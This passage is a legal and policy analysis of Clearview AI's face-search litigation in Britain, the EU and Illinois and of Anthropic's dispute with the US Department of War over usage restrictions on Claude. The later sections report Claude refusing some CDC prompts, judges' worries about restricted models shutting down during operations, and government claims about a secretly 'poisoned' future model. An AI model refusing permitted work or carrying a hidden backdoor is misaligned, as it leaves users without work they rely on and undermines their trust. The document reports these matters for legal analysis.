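States and cities can also buy jointly through a cooperative agreement, in which one state runs the bidding and negotiates a contract that others can adopt. This saves work, but the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that it can also lock many buyers into the same poor terms. Its analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of provisions were boilerplate, while 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. Those percentages don't measure how strong the provisions are, and a single good clause can protect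 a buyer substantially. Still, they suggest that a city shouldn't assume the lead state has negotiated limits on outside access.

Governments would also have to agree on the limits. Texas requires many of its sheriffs to seek immigration agreements with ICE, so it is unlikely to join a contract that forbids immigration searches. The states where Flock already applies its immigration filter would be more natural partners. Together they could demand more detailed search logs, a fixed sum for each unlawful search, and data deletion when a contract ends.

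States and cities could also share an auditor. If the auditor found a proxy search like San Francisco's, it could warn every agency the search had reached. But it would have no right to inspect searches that covered only cameras in Texas or Florida, even if the car being sought belonged to a Californian.

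## Clearview AI and regulators whose residents are searched by foreign police

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), relied on the vendor's legal duties to act against Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches. It had no contract to refuse, as a city buying license plate readers does, because the police forces using Clearview's tool were in other countries. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7,552,800 for breaking data protection law and ordered it to stop collecting and using UK residents' data and to delete what it had. More than four years later, the parties are still litigating whether the ICO had the power to do this.

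### What Clearview sells

The fullest public account of the service is in the Upper Tribunal's judgment in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), which draws on testimony from Clearview's general counsel. Programs called crawlers copy images from public websites. Software discards the images without faces and converts each remaining face into a numerical template. The database stores similar templates close together to make searches faster. Clearview saves each image with its web address, any caption, and the name and description on the social media profile it came from.

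The crawlers that collect images for Clearview don't get past passwords. Clearview's own open-web crawler skips sites with instructions excluding search engines, but its contractors' crawlers don't follow those instructions. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and, according to the law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), over 60 billion by March 2026.

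To search, a client uploads a photo, and the system compares it with the stored templates. It returns up to 120 images, marking close likenesses with a green circle and weaker ones with an amber circle. It gives no percentage and leaves the client to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The client can open the web page that an image came from. At a 2022 hearing, lawyers examined Clearview's stored images of one man, which showed him smoking, drinking, performing music and carrying a handgun. The images also included police mug shots and photos with a child who might have been his.

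Clearview keeps the photos that clients upload and the date and time of each search, so it has at least part of an audit log of foreign police searches. A regulator in London would probably have as much trouble obtaining that log as collecting the fine.

A few British clients tried Clearview's service between June 2019 and March 2020 and ran 721 searches. When the ICO acted two years later, Clearview's clients were in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico, the Dominican Republic and other countries. Clearview said they all did law enforcement or national security work, some as private contractors, and the ICO did not rebut this. A search by police in Brazil still involves British residents, because the system also compares the uploaded face with theirs.

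### Two rulings on the same facts

The ICO acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and the version of it that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Under Article 3(2)(b), the GDPR covers a company abroad if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behavior of people in the territory. Article 2(2)(a) excludes data used in an activity "which falls outside the scope of Union law", and the British version keeps that exclusion.

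Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to regulators' decisions, and won in October 2023. The Upper Tribunal, which reviews such rulings for legal errors, reversed that decision on October 6, 2025.

| Question | First-tier Tribunal, 2023 | Upper Tribunal, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does Clearview itself monitor people's behavior? | No | Yes |
| Is its work related to monitoring by its clients? | Yes | Yes |
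| Does serving foreign governments take its work outside the law? | Yes | No |

### What counts as monitoring

The First-tier Tribunal reasoned that a description of behavior needs a verb, so it would include where someone went or whom they met but not their height or hair color. By this reasoning, police who use Clearview to learn about people's behavior are monitoring them. The tribunal thought that Clearview itself was not monitoring anyone, because turning faces into numbers and sorting them is "an automated, mathematical exercise" that reveals nothing about what anyone did.

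The Upper Tribunal found this view of monitoring too narrow. It used the ICO's example of a hotel that records its lobby on camera. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that somebody could. Clearview objected that its staff can't see the data and that it sorts the images by face rather than by conduct. The tribunal replied that anyone who wants to monitor people would sort the data by person.

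The tribunal limited this broad definition by purpose, requiring that the collector have in view the later use of techniques for profiling individuals. Without that limit, the definition might cover ordinary search engines, which also copy billions of pages about people. Clearview built its database solely to let clients search for individuals, so it falls well within the limit. Other companies may find the limit harder to apply because "potential subsequent use" is a vague phrase.

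This part of the ruling could also be overturned on appeal. In Soriano v Forensic News (2021), a Court of Appeal judge said that merely assembling data about someone's behavior might not count as monitoring. The Upper Tribunal accepted that he seemed doubtful, but noted that Clearview also analyzes and sorts the data it gathers.

The ICO has a second ground if that reasoning fails, because both tribunals held that Clearview's work is related to its clients' monitoring. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, conceded that on an ordinary reading of "related to" the company would be in "grave difficulty". She argued for a narrow reading because legislatures don't usually regulate people in other countries, but the tribunal answered that this law expressly does. She also said that Clearview can't know what its clients do with their results, but the company's marketing had presented the service as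 a tool for investigating people.

Nobody showed that a foreign client had ever received a picture of a British resident. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that this had probably happened, given the size of the database and the international nature of crime. The inference seems fair, but it doesn't show how often it happened. Clearview argued that holding a very small amount of British data shouldn't bring it under the whole regulation. The Upper Tribunal said that proportionality matters when deciding on a penalty, not when deciding whether the law applies.

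### The clients' immunity

Both sides agreed that the law doesn't apply to foreign governments. The First-tier Tribunal concluded from this that it didn't apply to Clearview either, but the Upper Tribunal could find no reasoning to support that step.

Clearview's best argument, as Proops put it, is that the police uploading a photo and the company matching it are "two sides of the same coin". If Britain orders Clearview to delete faces, police in Brazil lose part of their tool, just as they would if Britain could give them orders directly. On this view, Britain would be regulating foreign police indirectly. American courts accepted a similar argument about federal contractors when they blocked state bans on private immigration detention.

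The Upper Tribunal rejected the argument for several reasons. The client uploads a photo and Clearview then runs the search, so their tasks are separate. Much of what the ICO objected to, such as copying and sorting faces, happens before any officer uploads a photo. Clearview also accepted that foreign governments could do their police work without its service.

Clearview didn't claim to be the servant or agent of its clients. International law can extend a state's immunity to a private company that acts as its agent, and the tribunal discussed a case in which a bullion bank had benefited from this immunity because it acted for a central bank. But the tribunal had seen no authority for giving immunity to an independent company that sells a service commercially. 5 Essex Chambers' *A clearer view of material scope* (2025) likewise distinguishes exercising a state's authority from commercial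 activity.

The ruling therefore depends on Clearview's independence from foreign governments. If a foreign government bought the database and ran it itself, British law would no longer apply to the searches. A company acting as a government's agent might also be protected, but it would have to show that it was exercising that government's authority.

Another of Clearview's arguments may be harder to dismiss. British law can't regulate monitoring by foreign police, so it seems odd for that monitoring to bring their supplier under British law. The tribunal first asked whether Clearview's own work was of a kind the law covers and then, as a separate question, whether that work was connected to monitoring people in Britain. The ICO pointed out that without this separation, if Clearview served British police, a different law would regulate the police but no data protection law would regulate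 Clearview's work for them.

### The appeal and the remitted case

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to a new First-tier panel. That panel must accept that the ICO had jurisdiction and decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalty was right. How often British faces appear in search results could matter at that stage.

In December 2025 Clearview got permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The court scheduled a hearing for October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the grounds of appeal, but it relies on an opponent's summary of them, filed by Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in support of the ICO.

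By that account, Clearview disputes all three of the Upper Tribunal's answers in the table. The appeal fails if Clearview monitors people itself, so it has to win on the first question. It must also win on either the second or the third.

*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. This is plausible, since a face doesn't show where its owner lives, so the company can't easily pick out British residents. But it seems a better argument for a narrower order than for the ICO having no jurisdiction.

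### The power to collect

Under Britain's Data Protection Act, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can't collect a penalty while an appeal is pending, and a company generally doesn't have to comply with an enforcement notice in the meantime. So Clearview has not had to pay or delete anything in Britain so far. Even if Clearview loses, the ICO will still have to find assets from which to collect the fine. Clearview had no corporate presence in Britain when the ICO acted, and American courts, which enforce many foreign judgments in private disputes, generally refuse to collect another country's fines.

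EU regulators have already faced this problem. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order. The fines total about €96 million.

There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of the fines. The company refused to pay the French fine, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023). It called the Dutch fine unlawful and unenforceable. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* states that the company has "rejected, ignored or evaded" its fines. The group's list of countries includes Austria, where the regulator found that Clearview had broken the law but imposed no fine.

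The decisions have changed little about the database either. Clearview once let UK residents ask it to stop using their images, but the tribunal described this option in the past tense. Clearview's British trials had ended two years before the ICO fined the company.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's own police for using the service illegally. The Dutch regulator warned that organizations in the Netherlands that used it could also expect large fines. A regulator can collect fines from its own country's police, so it can help keep Clearview out of the domestic market. But police in other countries can still search a database that includes the faces of that country's residents.

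The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into holding Clearview's managers personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its executives. A prosecution would matter most to executives who travel to Europe. Regulators might also act against Clearview's suppliers. According to the Upper Tribunal's judgment, an outside company hosts Clearview's images, and a hosting company with European offices would have more to lose than Clearview does. Whether a regulator could lawfully order such a company to stop hosting the images is untested.

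### The Illinois settlement

Clearview did change its business in May 2022, the same month as the British fine, to settle a lawsuit in Illinois. The ACLU and several community groups had sued it in a state court under the Biometric Information Privacy Act, the state's consent law for private companies. Clearview could not ignore an American court as it ignored French regulators. It agreed to the following terms:

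- Clearview may never again give most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its face database. The exceptions follow those in the Illinois act, which exempts some financial institutions, for example.
- For five years, it may not give access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police.
- For five years, it must keep trying to filter out photos taken in or uploaded from Illinois.
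- It must offer Illinois residents a form for blocking their faces from search results.
- It may no longer give individual police officers free trials without their employers' approval.

The settlement took away most of Clearview's private market but left it free to sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. Privacy International notes that ICE has several contracts with the company. Police in Leander, Texas, could also keep the account they used to run searches for Austin's detectives.

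The five-year ban on serving Illinois police may have gone further than state law. Because that law exempts contractors working for state and local government, Clearview could have argued that selling to the police was legal. The plaintiffs got the ban by agreement, and it binds only Clearview. A competitor with a similar database could still offer it to police in Chicago.

The photo filter is much weaker than the limits on sales. The tribunal found that Clearview blocked stored photos whose data placed them in Illinois. It also found that Clearview stopped making templates from images on servers with Illinois addresses, or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in the address. But Clearview estimated that only 2% of its images carried location data, because social media sites usually remove it. A Chicagoan's photo on a national website would probably get past the filter.

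The filter shows that Clearview can treat one territory differently when it has to. A British version could start with web addresses ending in ".uk", though it would miss British residents' photos on American platforms. The opt-out form is more reliable for the people who use it, because the company can search for their faces. However, they have to know that Clearview exists and send it another photo.

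The five-year terms run out around May 2027. Unless the parties or the legislature act, Clearview will then be able to sell to Illinois police again and stop filtering the state's photos. The nationwide ban on most private customers will remain. Illinois could replace the expiring limit on police without Clearview's consent by forbidding its own agencies to use such databases. A state ban on sales to ICE would face constitutional limits on regulating federal contractors.

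A separate federal class action over Clearview's use of people's photos is also unresolved. The proposed settlement would have given class members a 23% stake in the company, which couldn't afford to pay large damages. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit rejected it, calling the benefits for people outside certain states comparatively "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judges also thought the lawyers had not represented everyone involved. The decision does not affect the ACLU's settlement, but it again exposes Clearview to damages claims in courts that can reach its assets.

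### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the sale and use of AI systems and leaves the protection of personal data to the GDPR and related laws. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to organizations in the EU that use them. It also covers providers and users in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU.

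The AI Act applies abroad on different grounds from the GDPR. Suppose police in Brazil search Clearview for a woman who lives in Paris and use the result only in Brazil. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, the GDPR can apply to Clearview because its work relates to monitoring someone in the EU. The AI Act probably doesn't apply, because Clearview sold nothing in the EU and nobody used the output there. If the Brazilian police sent the match to French police for use in an investigation, the AI Act could apply to the search as well.

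Even then, Article 2 exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, provided they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights. Under the act's introductory text, the exemption may also cover bodies that a foreign government has entrusted with specific tasks in support of that cooperation. A vendor could cite that text to claim its client's exemption, as Clearview tried to do under the GDPR. But it would have to show that the foreign government had given it such a task, and an ordinary software subscription may not be enough.

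Another exemption covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of organization uses them. A private company can benefit from it, but Clearview would have trouble qualifying because it also serves ordinary police.

Where the act does apply, it prohibits Clearview's basic method. Article 5 bans selling or using AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the penalties for breaking it since August 2 of that year. The act's detailed rules on high-risk systems, which include many police uses of face recognition, were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2, 2027, but the proposal did not delay the scraping ban.

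A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Clearview, a €35 million fine would add to the about €96 million that EU regulators have apparently been unable to collect.

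## Anthropic's usage restrictions and the US Department of War

European regulators tried to limit Clearview's service against the company's wishes. In the dispute between the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, the vendor wanted the limits, and the customer was a national military. The Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War, was using Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models. Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike on its own.

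Usage restrictions are useful when a rule-maker has no authority over the user. A state can't regulate a federal agency, but the agency accepts a contract's limits when it signs. However, the agency has to agree to those limits, and the vendor has to find out when the agency breaks them. Clearview's ban on sharing access, for example, didn't stop the Leander police from running searches for Austin.

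Anthropic had even less control over its customer than most vendors do. Flock, for instance, can switch off a search option, but Anthropic supplied the department with a finished model, couldn't see how the department used it, and could rely only on the contract.

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy looser than the ordinary commercial one. By January 2026 the policy permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always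 prohibited the two disputed uses.

For a long time the department didn't treat these prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

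Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

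Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are inconsistent, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

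On February 26 Amodei refused in a public statement, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

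He made the designation formal on March 3, and within days the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

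| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A defense law Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
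| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld, 2 to 1, on September 25, 2026 |

The second definition is broader because it doesn't require an adversary, and "manipulate" can describe conduct that is neither secret nor hostile. The two rulings therefore don't formally contradict each other, although the judges clearly disagreed about what had happened.

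### The California ruling

Lin held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in § 3252. Michael had written in a four-page memo that the company was a supply chain risk because its restrictive terms gave it "an operational veto". Lin replied that the law targets covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not a supplier's open position on contract terms. She reasoned that the law would hardly limit the secretary if stubborn bargaining could make a vendor an adversary. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the statute's key terms "espionage verbs" and traces the law to a breach of classified networks in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive.

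The department also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered. In his letters, he asserted the conclusion without discussing any alternative, even though the department could have stopped buying Claude. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

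On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. There was direct evidence of this, because Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had violated due process. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

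The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin set aside the designation and blocked both Hegseth's order and the president's government-wide ban. She rejected one claim, that the president's order violated the constitutional separation of powers.

None of this gave Anthropic a right to limit what the department does. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and her order lets it end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

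### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

In April, the three appeals judges who later decided the case refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they reviewed it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a conflict, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

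Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Because nobody had shown that Anthropic sabotaged Claude or planned to, the department's case depended heavily on the last and loosest part of the definition, the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use.

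Katsas and Rao held that the department had ample support for finding a risk that the statute covers. Katsas relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it doesn't want the model to perform. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

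On this reading, a vendor can pose a risk of manipulation through how it designs its own product, even if it announces the design and means no harm. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. The structure of the list also counts against the majority's reading, because courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, and here "manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions. In the majority's favor, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", presumably so that the new law would cover more.

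The evidence about the overseas operation is weaker than Katsas's summary suggests. According to Lin's order, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the department, questioning the use of Claude in the operation. Michael identified nothing the company did to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

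Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute didn't authorize the action against Anthropic, so she didn't need to decide the free speech claim, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The majority also found no due process violation. In its view, the department had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and give notice later when it finds an urgent national security interest.

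CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might trigger it. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in a narrow definition. Its concern is still reasonable because developers commonly train AI models to refuse some requests.

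### Free speech and the order of events

Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, and they considered much the same sequence of events, but they disagreed about whether that advocacy caused the designation.

Katsas noted that the department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the advocacy, was the cause, and wrote that "The nub of this dispute was contractual". He gave little weight to Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

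Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the earlier period of cooperation. She reasoned that the two prohibitions couldn't explain the punishment by themselves, because they had been in place for about two years without any penalty. The disagreement becoming public was what had changed.

Katsas explains the timing better. The department hadn't demanded that the two prohibitions be removed before the fall of 2025, so its earlier tolerance is weak evidence of how it would react to a refusal. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, or why Trump's ban covered agencies with no military role. Lin had to account for those measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion under § 4713.

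The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin required Anthropic to show that speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. That difference can decide the case when motives are mixed, as they probably were here.

### What a vendor controls after delivery

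Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If that were true, a usage restriction would come with an off switch, and the department's alarm would be easy to understand. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it has no such switch, and the government didn't rebut it. Lin's order describes the arrangement:

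- Anthropic gives the model to the department or its main contractor. After that, it can't access the model, alter it or shut it down.
- The delivered model is static and doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it.
- The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before the department approves it for use.
- Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but the company can't read the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything.

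The government eventually changed its argument. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the danger was a future model that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Lin answered that many software suppliers could hide something in an update. The department controls when it installs a new model, and it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering.

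Katsas emphasized control that a vendor exercises before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and has blocked it from tasks such as making biological weapons. The effects of this training remain after the company loses access to the model. Katsas described "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

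There is some evidence for this concern. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Testing can find such refusals in situations the testers think of, but an operation may produce a situation they didn't test.

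However, the same is true of any model that a company has trained to refuse things, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The two disputed prohibitions were purely contractual. If Anthropic had deleted them on February 27, the models already on the department's systems would have behaved as before. Anthropic's refusal to delete them could at most be evidence of what it might train into a later version. The government's lawyers similarly argued that the risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which makes the designation harder to defend as a response to a contract term.

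The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a problem for vendors that want effective restrictions. A limit built into a product usually works better than a promise because the customer can't ignore it, but the majority treated built-in limits as part of the risk. A vendor that sells to federal agencies may now prefer to put its limits only in the contract, where it can't enforce them technically. A state that required companies to build limits on federal users into their products could expose those companies to the same kind of exclusion if the agency could show a national security risk.

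### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the full court could still rule for the department after a rehearing.

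The government can also contest Lin's ruling. It had appealed her preliminary order from March, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on department work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors. California's order N-5-26 may also help Anthropic keep selling to that state.

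The government has acted inconsistently. In March, the Department of War called Anthropic's products a security risk. In April, its National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

### The federal purchase clause and rival vendors

Hegseth's January memorandum covers only his department. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, considered a similar term for its AI contracts. Its March 2026 draft clause would have let the government use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The GSA removed that wording in a revised draft in June.

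The March wording could have affected police technology more than the military dispute did. If GSA had put the clause in its contracts for AI tools used by Homeland Security, a vendor selling through those contracts could not have barred ICE from, for example, lawfully using its product on protesters. Without the wording, a vendor can ask for such a limit, though the agency can refuse and buy from someone else. The June revision doesn't change Hegseth's instruction for military contracts.

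Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI, one of its main competitors, announced a deal to supply the department. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was an angry competitor writing to his own staff, so the memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI's contract allows. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacity.

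Anthropic's refusal kept it from endorsing two uses it considered unsafe, but it couldn't prevent them, because the department could buy another company's model. A usage restriction limits a powerful customer only if the customer can't easily find a substitute, or if the main vendors all insist on similar terms. Hegseth made similar terms less likely by telling his staff, in his memorandum, to demand the same concession from every AI vendor.

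The cost to Anthropic also gives other vendors a reason to accept the government's terms. The company estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the $200 million agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's rulings have prevented part of the damage, but a smaller company might not have been able to afford the lawsuits.

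### Who should decide

The department's supporters argue that an elected government should decide which lawful uses of AI the military needs. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Separate limits from each vendor would also be hard to manage, since an officer would have to know which uses are forbidden for each model. It would be unworkable in combat for the department to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception, which Michael said the company had proposed in December 2025.

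Amodei accepted much of this argument. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He claimed only that a company may decline to supply its product for uses it considers unsafe or undemocratic. Thayer accepts a version of that claim, writing that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". They disagree about whether a vendor can decline part of the business and keep the rest, and about what the government may do in response. Ending the contract is an ordinary response, and Anthropic had offered to help with it. Trying to cut the company off from unrelated customers goes well beyond what the department needed to control its own operations.

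The promise of "all lawful uses" also protects people only as far as the law does. Federal agencies can buy location records from data brokers, and the courts haven't settled whether searching license plate histories requires a warrant. An AI model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people, and every step might be legal, or at least not clearly illegal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (ACLU and CDT, 2026). A court may also never decide whether a disputed use is lawful, and Illinois's suit over face scans has so far not produced such a ruling.

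These gaps are a good reason for a vendor to hesitate, but a contract is a poor way to fill them. Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the department and offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions, and the public had no say in which ones it kept. A future chief executive could give up the last two. Congress could instead write limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.
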